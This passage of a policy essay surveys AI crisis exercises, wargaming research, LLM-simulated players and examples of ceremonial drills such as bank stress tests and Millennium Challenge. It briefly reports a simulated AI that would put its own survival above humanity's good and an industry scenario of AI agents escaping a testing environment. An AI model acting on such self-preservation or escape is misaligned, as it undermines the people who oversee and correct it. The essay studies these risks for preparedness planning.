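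The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, uses more individual roles in its exercise. The exercise follows the group's scenario AI 2027, in which AI systems speed up AI research and surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon session with about a dozen players. One player was the US president, another was his chief of staff, and a third represented everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

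At the start, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. He points out that he could not plan as well as the superintelligence he was playing, so the exercise may make such an AI look easier to control than it would be.

Dice could be useful in a release exercise that continues after the launch. If the organisers decide whether the released model turns out to be dangerous, participants may suspect them of favouring one side. Rolling dice would avoid that suspicion, provided that an outside expert set the odds. The result would still not prove whether the decision to launch was wise.

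AI Futures Project's *About Us* invites other groups to run the exercise themselves or have the project run it for them. Adler's account shows how the exercise works and that it affected one experienced player, but it is not evidence of how presidents or companies would act. A decision to release a model can come up during play, but participants do not start with test results and a launch date, which an exercise about oversight would give them.

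### Exercises with company staff in the room

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought officials and companies together to simulate an attack on an AI system. More than 50 experts, including staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that the agency kept the details of the simulated incident secret, as is usual for such exercises.

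Its main result was modest but practical. Government officials and the companies learned whom to call on the other side in an emergency. Having those contacts might have helped in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of whether the company's chief executive was reachable, but neither side would have learned from them who had the authority to withdraw the model.

CISA planned to use the lessons from its first exercise in a playbook on AI security incidents. After a second exercise, it published the playbook in January 2025 as guidance on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information. Unlike most exercises on advanced AI, these produced a document that people could use in a real incident. The playbook covers how to respond to an attack or a vulnerability, but does not help anyone decide whether to launch a model.

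CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a day-long discussion in spring 2025 among participants from government, universities and business. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report urges governments to begin work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it describes its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

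RAND used five of its exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do when governments act too slowly. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from these exercises with interviews and earlier research. They recommend that developers set up formal routes for escalating concerns and write down their reasons for considering a model safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could also demand evidence of good risk management before doing business with a developer.

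Both kinds of measure can affect releases. A tester who finds a dangerous capability needs a way to reach someone who can delay the launch, and an insurer might refuse cover if none exists. Cibralic and colleagues drew on three kinds of evidence, so it is unclear how much the exercises contributed.

### What developers rehearse

Developers have promised to hold exercises of their own. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that an internal advisory group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The company wanted staff to practise responding to fast-moving emergencies, and to find out whether their responses would withstand pressure from its own business and culture. The second aim is close to the purpose of a stress test of oversight. To meet it, a drill would have to include the people who exert the pressure, such as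 the manager responsible for the launch date.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises for three kinds of emergency. Staff would prepare to pause training when a model reached a capability threshold, to respond to a security breach involving model weights, and to deal with severe jailbreaks of a released model, restricting access if necessary. The third emergency resembles what happened to Fable 5 less than two years later. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had rehearsed that situation, or whether any rehearsal had included an order from a government that disagreed with the company about how severe the jailbreak was.

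A promise to pause at a threshold also depends on everybody being able to tell when the model has reached it. If the organisers of a drill announce at the start that the model has crossed the threshold, staff practise pausing but not deciding whether a pause is necessary.

In California, a company whose published framework says that it holds an annual drill may be legally required to hold one. But the state could not easily object to an undemanding drill unless the framework also specified what the drill should cover and who should take part.

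In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of that report, says the executives expect a large event, most probably a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. In one scenario, a swarm of AI agents breaks out of a company's internal testing environment. In another, someone finds an unexpected way to misuse a model already available. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

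OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that many large companies plan for disasters this way. The AI labs' planning is unusual because the planners expect their own industry's products to cause the disaster.

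The planning described in the report is largely political. Planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly against AI after a catastrophe. They also expected this to be difficult, because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI and anybody can already download capable open-weight models. The companies are responding mainly by educating members of Congress. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, they hope to influence the laws that politicians will consider after a catastrophe.

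A company has good reasons to prepare for the political reaction to a catastrophe, and legislators who understand the technology will probably write better laws. But an exercise about that reaction takes the catastrophe as given, so participants need not ask whether the company should have released the model. The facilitator could raise that question with little extra effort by having each executive write down, after the discussion of Congress, which of the company's earlier decisions would look worst to an investigating committee and who could have stopped it. The answers would amount to a pre-mortem of the company's oversight, though its lawyers might object to a written record.

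OpenAI's statement is too general to show whether any of its exercises deal with releases. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before Axios published its report, so its staff have made a real decision about a release. OpenAI has not described any exercise in enough detail to show whether they rehearsed it.

### How much of this record concerns releases

Here a release decision includes restricting or withdrawing a model that is already in use. Even with that broad definition, few of the exercises put one before the participants:

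| Exercise | Sessions and participants | Was a release decision on the table? | Who had a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 people | No | US government only |
| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | No, but participants had to judge a developer's claims | US government only |
| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 people | Partly: whether to restrict AI models during a pandemic | US government only |
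| RAND Europe | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 people each | Partly: whether to restrict a model already in use | National cabinets only |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games | Only if players raised it | Governments and companies, but no separate boards |
| AI Futures Project | About 12 people in the session Adler describes | Only if players raised it | The US president, AI safety and the AI itself, among others |
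| CISA, June 2024 | 1 session, more than 50 people | No; it rehearsed the response to a cyberattack | Companies and government agencies |
| Companies' own exercises | Not public | Not known | Not known |

Nearly all the published exercises are about responding to a crisis, or about competition between countries and companies over several years. None presents a developer's management, its board and a regulator with a model that is ready for launch but has conflicting test results. None is known to have given directors a role of their own. The exercises therefore provide no direct evidence about how often these parties would disagree over a release, or about what. RAND has other scenarios not described here, and companies keep theirs private, so somebody may have held such an exercise without publishing it.

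The gap partly reflects who organises the exercises. RAND studies national security and advises governments, so its participants play senior officials. Intelligence Rising was designed to explore how the technology might develop over years, and a dispute about one launch would take up too much of a game. Much of this work also predates June 2026, and few people expected the US government to stop a release before then. Organisers starting now have less reason to leave the question out.

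Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Bartels's classification of policy games into four kinds by purpose: exploring how experts understand a problem, changing the conditions to see how decisions change, looking for new options, and judging players' actions against a standard. The RAND exercises mostly explore a problem, which makes sense for a technology that does not yet exist. To study disagreement over a release, organisers need the second kind. They could give several groups the same model and change only the outside tester's score or the time left before a rival's launch.

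Some results of the existing exercises are still useful for designing one about a release. Officials in Europe depended on the developer's account of the risk, and American participants had no quick way to check a company's claim. There was also disagreement in Viral Uplift about whether restricting models helps at all. Organisers should expect the same problems before a launch, but people may not resolve them in the same way. In an emergency, officials will probably accept burdens that they would refuse to impose on a company whose model has not yet harmed anyone.

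RAND's backcasting exercise would be the easiest to turn into a test of oversight, because participants already look back from a crisis to what might have prevented it. After the FlowGPT scenario, the organisers could add an hour in which some of the officials play the developer's managers, its directors, the regulator and the ministry that funded the model. The story would return to three weeks before the launch, and each party would receive the test results available then. Each would write down separately whether it would have released FlowGPT and whether it thought it had the power to stop the others.

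## How well exercises predict real decisions

Even if every official in the FlowGPT exercise wrote that they would have held the model back, the real managers, directors and regulators might still have released it. The published exercises on advanced AI don't test how closely players' decisions match those of real decision-makers, but researchers have compared role-play with real decisions in other fields, mostly in disputes over pay and business deals.

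### Role-play as a forecast

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried to predict how generating companies would behave in a new wholesale market. Its executives played the managers of those companies in a series of trading simulations. They behaved so differently from what they expected of the real market that Contact ignored the result. A manager later admitted that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had harmed the company.

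Companies probably retell such stories more often when the exercise was right. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, therefore compared three groups of forecasters on six real conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with much at stake. All three groups received the same description of a conflict and the same list of possible decisions. People without special knowledge picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same using their expertise. In the third group, each person played one role and met the players of the other roles, typically for 30 to 60 minutes. The decision they reached counted as their forecast.

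Across the six conflicts, unaided judgement was correct in an average of 28 per cent of forecasts, about the same as choosing at random (27 per cent). Game theorists were correct in 37 per cent and role-players in 64 per cent.

Some critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, looked up which kinds game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, such as contests over a shared resource, and added three new conflicts to match. He also dropped one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the remaining eight:

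| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker that wanted to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
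| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 250 times. However, when Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected, their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50 per cent of the time and novice role-players 40 per cent.

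One likely reason is that someone who only reads a file has to imagine how each side will react to the other, while role-players find out by negotiating. Taking a role also changes how people read the evidence. Green cites an experiment in which participants read the same material about a lawsuit and estimated a fair judgement. Their estimates favoured the side they expected to represent. A student who plays a regulator may acquire some of a regulator's bias in the same way.

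#### Case selection and the list of answers

Role-players made 49 per cent fewer errors than game theorists in the four conflicts that game theorists forecast best, and 45 per cent fewer in the other four. This suggests that role-play's advantage didn't arise because Green picked conflicts that were unusually hard for game theorists. But eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green acknowledges that he chose ones with readily available information. A dispute between a developer's management and its board usually stays private, so anyone describing it for role-players would have much less information.

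Forecasters also chose from a list that always contained the right answer. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up this list after the conflict had ended. In the other two, the football players and the nurses, role-play still beat unaided judgement, by 60 per cent to 13 per cent and by 82 per cent to 64 per cent. Organisers of a release exercise have to write any such list without knowing what will happen, which is harder.

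The conflict that Green dropped is the most similar to a release decision. It concerned the directors of a drug company and the consumers of one of its products. Green excluded it because only the directors had roles, so the players could not negotiate with the other side. People who played the directors made the same choice as the real board in 76 per cent of 83 role-plays. People who only judged what the directors would do were right in 34 per cent of cases, and the game theorists were right in 84 per cent. When a board decides alone, assuming that it will protect the company's interests may therefore work as well as a role-play. Role-play has more to offer when the result depends on how several parties respond to one another.

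#### Students in place of officeholders

Most of the role-players were university students with no experience of running a steel company or a union. Green tested in two ways whether their inexperience mattered. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steel company's managers, he gave the chairman's role to a student who had come forward as a natural leader, and the financial and planning roles to students good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the decision made in real life, as did five of the other nine. He also had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators play the nurses' dispute. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both named the real outcome when he asked how the talks would have ended.

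Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, concludes that expertise does not appear to affect accuracy, but two groups of experienced negotiators are too few to confirm this for role-play. Students can also imagine a pay negotiation more easily than the work of a security official who has read a classified report.

Another weakness is that the research comes from a small circle of people. J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts. Armstrong also concluded, in a commentary called *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), that any bias in the design favoured the game theorists. He has a point, since the game theorists could take as long as they liked and skip conflicts they found difficult. But they do not seem to have built formal models, so the studies compared role-play with their judgement and did not really test game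 theory.

#### One run or several

Even if a release exercise worked as well as Green's role-plays, a single run would predict the wrong decision more than a third of the time. Of the 17 groups that played the steel company's managers from the same briefing, seven reached a different decision from the real managers. Green got much better results by taking the most common decision across all the runs of each conflict, which was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. Repetition evens out differences between groups, but it can't correct an error that most of them share, as happened with the artists' protest, where most groups chose a decision close to the real one but not the same.

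### Wargames as evidence

Political scientists have examined the same problem in wargames, many of which involve no fighting. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames let researchers study rare events on which other evidence is scarce. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists their four reasons for expecting players to behave more realistically than survey respondents: players become immersed in the events, can be real experts, deal with other people, and face the consequences of their own decisions.

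All four reasons apply to a well-run release exercise, but they are only reasons to think it more realistic than a questionnaire. As Tecott objects, people may still behave differently in a game than they would with millions of lives at stake. *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020) also reports significant errors in a sample of declassified professional games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine.

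Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors advise designers to aim for realism, not prediction. Tecott finds this too modest, because learning from a game why people made a decision should help in predicting similar decisions. She is right if the prediction is conditional. An exercise on the invented case could support a claim that directors are more likely to delay a release if they see the outside tester's result of 9 out of 20 before management sets a date, but it could hardly show that a particular board will delay a particular model next March.

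Researchers have not settled how much players' expertise matters. Andrew Reddie's slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list "elite" against "non-elite" play as a subject for further work. For a release exercise, the answer probably depends on what the exercise is meant to find out. Stand-ins may be good enough to show how a tight deadline affects a negotiation, but they would not know if the real directors never read the appendix in which management reports outside test results.

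#### Many short games or a few rich ones

Organisers rarely repeat a wargame under identical conditions, and many run theirs only once, with players from similar backgrounds. In *Next-generation wargames*, an article in Science, Reddie and his colleagues argue for collecting large sets of results from games that other researchers can replicate. Several of them then helped to build such a game, which Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) describe in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*. It is about three fictional countries with nuclear weapons, and thousands of people have played it in hundreds of sessions. The researchers assign players at random to different starting conditions and change one thing at a time, such as which weapons are available, so that they can attribute a difference in behaviour to that change. The online version also records every action and message automatically.

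Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) argue in *Wargames as Data* that designers have to trade off three goals: results they can analyse, a realistic setting, and players who care what happens. One of the games they compare is the International Crisis War Game, in which experts spend three hours playing a national security cabinet against a scripted opponent. Nothing the players do in the first round changes the second, so the groups are easy to compare, but the players never experience the consequences of their decisions. The three-hour release exercise has the same weakness, because the model goes to 20 vetted firms whatever the parties decide.

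In Island Intercept, by contrast, players representing the United States and China respond to each other, and an umpire uses dice to settle the results. This format is more engaging, but players may caricature the government they represent. Inventing countries does not completely solve this problem. Players of SIGNAL treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing on the board indicated this. In a release exercise, players might likewise treat an invented developer as if it were Anthropic or OpenAI.

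By a rough calculation, a reliable comparison takes dozens of games. Suppose boards would delay the release in 30 per cent of games when the outside score is 6, and in 70 per cent when it is 9. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, organisers would need about 24 games with each score. With eight players per game, that is nearly 400 people, but no developer has that many directors and few officials could spare the time.

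Short games with stand-ins are the practical way to find out whether a factor such as the score, the deadline or the order of the messages generally affects decisions. A detailed exercise with the actual officeholders is better for finding factors nobody had thought to vary, such as a rule that two departments interpret differently. Organisers could hold the detailed exercise first, then use short games to check whether any problem it uncovers also arises with other people.

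### Language models as players

Language models could let organisers repeat exercises with very little effort. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a free program that can run an entire discussion-based exercise without people. For each player, the program sends a language model the story so far, a short persona describing the player's outlook, and a question about what the player would do. To simulate a team, it collects an answer from each member and has the team's leader merge them into a joint response. The model also acts as the control team, turning all the players' plans into an account of what happens next, and is instructed to include unexpected consequences. Organisers can hide parts of the story from some players, and a human can take over any role.

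Hogan and Brennen used the program to simulate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. The exercise takes a small group of people at least 20 minutes, and the simulation took less than a minute. But a single simulated player stood in for the whole group, so the simulation could not produce disagreement. A simulated team can also hide disagreement, because the leader's merged answer may leave out an objection. Keeping every member's separate answer would preserve such objections for anyone studying disagreement.

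In a second test, two simulated leaders faced a crisis over a disputed province. Each leader had either a "dove" persona, which aimed to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, which put national aims first even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. The trend is also weak evidence of realism. The personas specified whether each leader would accept a war, so the trend mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

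*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, with those of language models simulating teams in the same crisis. The models' decisions differed from the experts'. How they differed depended on which model the researchers used and whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among its members. The simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

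These results need not contradict Hogan and Brennen's, because a persona that states a goal gives a model clearer guidance than one that describes a character. Personas for a release exercise would also need explicit goals. But if the organisers write that a director "will not risk a lawsuit", they have largely determined the director's decision themselves.

Both studies date from 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may keep to a persona better and write more convincing discussions. They would still lack information about what a particular chair promised the chief executive in private, or which director the others listen to. Running a model a thousand times would show how much its answers vary, but they could all be wrong about the board in the same way. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a scientific programme to calibrate AI players before anyone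 relies on them.

Past disputes are difficult to use for calibration because a model may have read how they ended. Green could leave out forecasters who recognised a conflict, but it is hard to tell what a model remembers. A fairer test would use new scenarios. The organisers would record the model's forecast of each director's decision, then collect the directors' sealed judgements and compare the two. The model should also have to predict more accurately than a simple rule, such as "the board does whatever management recommends". Such a rule may be right most of the time, so a model could score well without having learned anything about the directors.

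Until a model passes such a test, it is most useful before the real exercise. Organisers could run it through 21 versions of the invented case, combining every outside score from 6 to 12 with three different deadlines, and check the answers for signs of ambiguous wording or missing facts in the briefing. A simulated lawyer's answers may show that "release" needs defining, for example, and the organisers can then correct the briefing without using up an hour of the directors' time. They should not use the model to choose the score at which the real parties will disagree, because that depends on the parties' thresholds, which are not available to the model.

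### Four ways a release exercise can mislead

Decisions in an exercise have no real consequences for the participants. A manager who delays a fictional model loses no bonus, and a director who approves it will not have to answer in court for a disaster. Reddie and colleagues point out that players who don't care about the result may decide carelessly. The organisers could raise the stakes by agreeing that the company will adopt the participants' decision as its working rule unless somebody objects within a month. The evidence for adding incentives is mixed, since rewards made people more independent in some conformity experiments and less independent in others. Exercises without stakes can still be useful, as Green's role-players earned nothing for accuracy and predicted most decisions correctly. But they were forecasting other people's disputes, and had no reason to make themselves look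 more careful than they were.

*Time is too short.* A three-hour exercise leaves no time for a director to change her mind overnight or for a rumour to spread over several days. Organisers can run the most urgent part in real time, as with the 30-minute order in the invented case, and leave several days between the other turns. Green's results suggest that people can reproduce the outcome of a long dispute in about an hour, but he did not compare short role-plays with long ones, so the case for adding days rests on plausibility. It is strongest when the exercise concerns who tells whom and how quickly, because compressing the time changes that.

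*Players perform for the regulator.* With an official in the room, a chief executive may choose a delay that she would never accept in reality, and the official may be wary of setting a precedent. Having players write their answers privately is the remedy with the best experimental support. It reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's work, but their students had no reason to fear the people around them. Letchford and colleagues expect anonymous online play to reduce the pressure to act as one's organisation would want, but anonymity is harder to arrange for a developer with only one head of safety. The organisers can measure the effect by having each group play the same scenario with and without the regulator, with half the groups starting with the regulator present. If managers would delay a release at a score of 11 without an official present and at 8 with one, the score of 8 is a poor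 guide to what they would do in their jobs.

*Designers write their own expectations into the scenario.* Tecott warns that the people who decide the results of players' moves sometimes push a game in the direction they want without admitting it. A designer who wants players to leave more worried about AI will also make different choices from one who wants to learn what they would do. Green used safeguards that are easy to copy. Neutral but informed observers wrote his descriptions, and where he could, he had people from the real dispute check them. In the nurses' case, the principal negotiators for both sides cooperated. Before a release exercise, a manager and an official who won't be taking part could each check the briefing for slant.

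Random assignment to different versions, as in SIGNAL, is the best-supported method, but it doesn't remove a slant that both versions share. If both briefings call the rival "reckless", the organisers can't learn how much that word influenced the players by comparing the two groups. They could instead give the same facts to two writers, one who expects the board to be too lax and one who expects it to be too cautious, and randomly assign groups to the two scenarios. If the groups' decisions differ, the way the writers told the story affected the result.

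## What separates an informative exercise from a ceremonial one

An exercise is informative if nobody fixed its result in advance and the result could change what the parties believe or do. A ceremonial exercise shows diligence but could not have produced an unwelcome result or a change. For example, managers, directors and officials might work through the invented case, agree that it was valuable and learn nothing, while the developer can still tell investors that it rehearses its release decisions. This can happen even when the briefing is unbiased. The organisers need not be cynical, and they may not realise that their exercise is ceremonial.

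### Why organisations put on a show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Organisations then keep these structures separate from daily work so that neither disrupts the other. A programme of exercises can become such a structure, because a developer that holds an annual drill looks just as careful to outsiders if the drill is easy.

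The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often cannot observe the quality of the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce the records they look for. An auditor could confirm that a release exercise took place, that eight people attended and that somebody filed a report, without learning whether the directors would have delayed the model.

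In *Mission Improbable*, Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that the planners had never experienced, such as rebuilding society after a nuclear war. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" because people present them as promises they can keep. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, retells how the US Postal Service planned its chain of command and transport for after a nuclear attack, and how members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. Planners make such documents look credible by treating a rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. An electrical utility, for instance, bases its plan for a reactor accident on what it does after storms. A developer could make the same mistake by rehearsing the withdrawal of a dangerous model as if it were the reversal of an ordinary faulty update. Its engineers know how to reverse an update, but they have probably never done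 so under a government order that the company's lawyers want to contest.

Clarke thinks these plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press, not simply from powerful managers trying to deceive the public. A regulator may therefore want a ceremonial exercise as much as the developer does, because it too has to show that it is doing something. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to reports written after disasters. Many exist to prove that somebody in authority has acted, and it is hard to test whether anyone has learned from them. After-action reports on exercises have the same weakness.

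According to Guillén, Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents do harm. Clarke suggests in some places that they leave daily routines unchanged, but argues in others that they make organisations less vigilant, and that prevention can suffer when people believe there is a good plan for dealing with failure. Guillén suspects that the second view is right. That view is more worrying for model releases, because a board that believes the company can withdraw any model within an hour may approve a riskier launch.

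Even an undemanding exercise helps participants meet one another, learn whom to call and get used to discussing bad news. CISA got at least these benefits from its first AI exercise in 2024. There is little evidence that exercises do more. Most evaluations of exercises for health emergencies, including many that Skryabina and colleagues collected in a 2017 review, rely on participants' reports of what they learned and how confident they feel. Very few compare how people who did and didn't take part performed in a later emergency. A company can build the same contacts and habits with less effort through a joint briefing, which people are less likely to mistake for proof that its oversight works.

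### Two bank stress tests

At the end of 2008, all of the 19 largest US bank holding companies had more capital than the law required, many by a wide margin, so an audit would have passed them all. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes how, in February 2009, supervisors set out to estimate how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010 if the recession turned out worse than forecasters expected. Under the adverse scenario, the banks would lose 9.1 per cent of their loans in two years, more than US banks had lost in the worst years of the 1930s. The banks made the first estimates using ranges that the supervisors supplied, and had to provide evidence for any estimate outside those ranges. The supervisors then checked the banks' estimates and made their own.

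Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion. The supervisors reduced that to $75 billion after counting asset sales and other steps the banks had taken since December, as well as revenues that were better than assumed. Each of the ten had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. A bank that could not raise the money privately in time could apply to the Treasury.

The European stress test of July 2010, coordinated by the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), covered 91 banks. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reports that seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. About four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, and both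 banks were waiting for a share of the money.

Sceptics had called the test too easy from the start, and DW's *Stress tests* (2010) reports that some dismissed it as a "placebo" for the market. But an easy scenario can't be the whole explanation. ForexLive's *Says Ireland Budget Deficit Efforts “Broadly On Track* reports that Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, said about a week before the results came out that the two banks had already passed a national test with heavier loan losses than the European one. Severity helps only if the scenario covers the right danger and uses sound figures. CEBS tested whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses but did not directly test liquidity, their ability to pay what they owe today. The designers of a release exercise can leave a similar gap if they make the test scores ever more alarming but never include a model that ignores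 its users' instructions.

The European test was meant to show investors that banks did not need more capital, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). An exercise with that purpose is difficult to fail. The more important difference is that the US supervisors had prepared for bad news, although they also wanted to restore confidence and gave that as their reason for publishing the results. They had set a deadline for banks to fix any problems, and the Treasury had money ready. CEBS left this to national supervisors, who would agree a timetable with each bank. A supervisor with no money to rescue a failing bank has a strong reason not to find one. Similarly, a developer that has not planned for a month's delay will be reluctant to hold an exercise that might show that one is needed.

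*Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares several bank stress tests by how financial markets reacted. US bank shares rose by almost 20 per cent in the six months after the 2009 results and became less volatile. European bank shares held fairly steady after the 2010 test, but the cost of insuring government debt kept rising. Governments and central banks took many other actions in those months, so the markets' reaction is only rough evidence about the tests. The banks' capital is a better measure of what followed. By the end of 2012, 18 of the US banks had increased their combined common equity from $393 billion to $792 billion, though new rules and returning profits must have contributed.

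Europe repeated its test in 2011. Two large banks, Dexia of Belgium and Bankia of Spain, passed but needed major restructuring within months. By then Ireland had brought in outside consultants to estimate its banks' losses and had held its own test. According to The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*, the Irish test was so much more thorough that the European result mattered little.

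### A war game with a fixed ending

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test new ideas for fast, high-technology warfare against an invented state in the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force, Red. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes how Red responded to an ultimatum by striking first, using explosive-laden speedboats and missiles fired from land, aircraft and commercial ships. Red sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes.

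The controllers refloated the ships because live troops were waiting to rehearse a landing and had only a 36-hour window. A restart can be reasonable if everybody records what happened the first time. But the controllers then forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open, where the American side could destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game.

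Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is more measured than his public description of the exercise as "rigged". He estimated how much each restriction would affect anyone's ability to assess the new ideas, and rated several restrictions as minor. The report also addresses an obvious objection to Red's victory, that a flaw in the simulation had stopped American ships from shooting down missiles launched from the air. A retired naval officer recalculated the battle without any hits from those missiles and found that the Americans would have lost just one ship fewer. The controllers had declared only four ships destroyed, a figure that Van Riper says they based on how many ships the American side needed to continue.

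Van Riper had a grievance and had distrusted the new ideas before the exercise, but U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* concedes his main point, that controllers restricted Red until the end state was scripted. The report still calls the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts.

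Readers of the planning documents could have predicted this. The analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the central idea, with no option to reject it. A release exercise would have the same flaw if its objectives allowed the board to confirm, refine or revise the safety framework but not to conclude that it does not work.

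Zenko still considers the game highly useful. B. B. Bell, the general who lost the ships, said that everybody learned from the defeat, and he later had at least 20 red teams set up in his commands. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) uses the game to teach how not to run one, and Anderson had been a member of Red. These judgements can all be right, because Bell learned from the unscripted part of the game, whereas the Command reported on the part it had scripted.

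### Findings that nobody acted on in time

In July 2004, emergency officials from 50 organisations met in Baton Rouge for five days to plan for an invented storm, Hurricane Pam, according to *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a press release from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. In the scenario, more than a million people left their homes and water topped the levees around New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

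The Pam scenario was a good guess, but the follow-up was poor. Louisiana had sought federal money for such planning since 1999. When the money came, FEMA reduced it, and the states gave up their plan to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, using a less severe storm instead. A follow-up session was delayed until July 2005. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins, whose committee investigated the response to Katrina, said that the project produced no further planning documents before the city needed them. State and local officials replied that they had put some of Pam's ideas into practice and that this had reduced the harm. Both claims may be true, and nobody can measure how much worse the response would have been without the exercise. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006),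 Senate testimony by the head of the company that ran the exercise, describes the events as planning workshops. Because their main product was supposed to be a plan, the lost year did more damage than it would have done to an exercise meant only as a test.

FEMA controlled the exercise's budget and would also have to lead the federal response to a real storm. It could therefore make the exercise easier by cutting the budget, without writing any of the scenario. The same could happen at an AI developer if the manager who wants to launch a model also pays for the exercise.

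In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how the United Kingdom would cope with an influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it. Some follow-up work had stopped while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Cygnus also began with the virus already widespread, so it could not test whether the government could contain an outbreak. Most published exercises on advanced AI have the same limitation.

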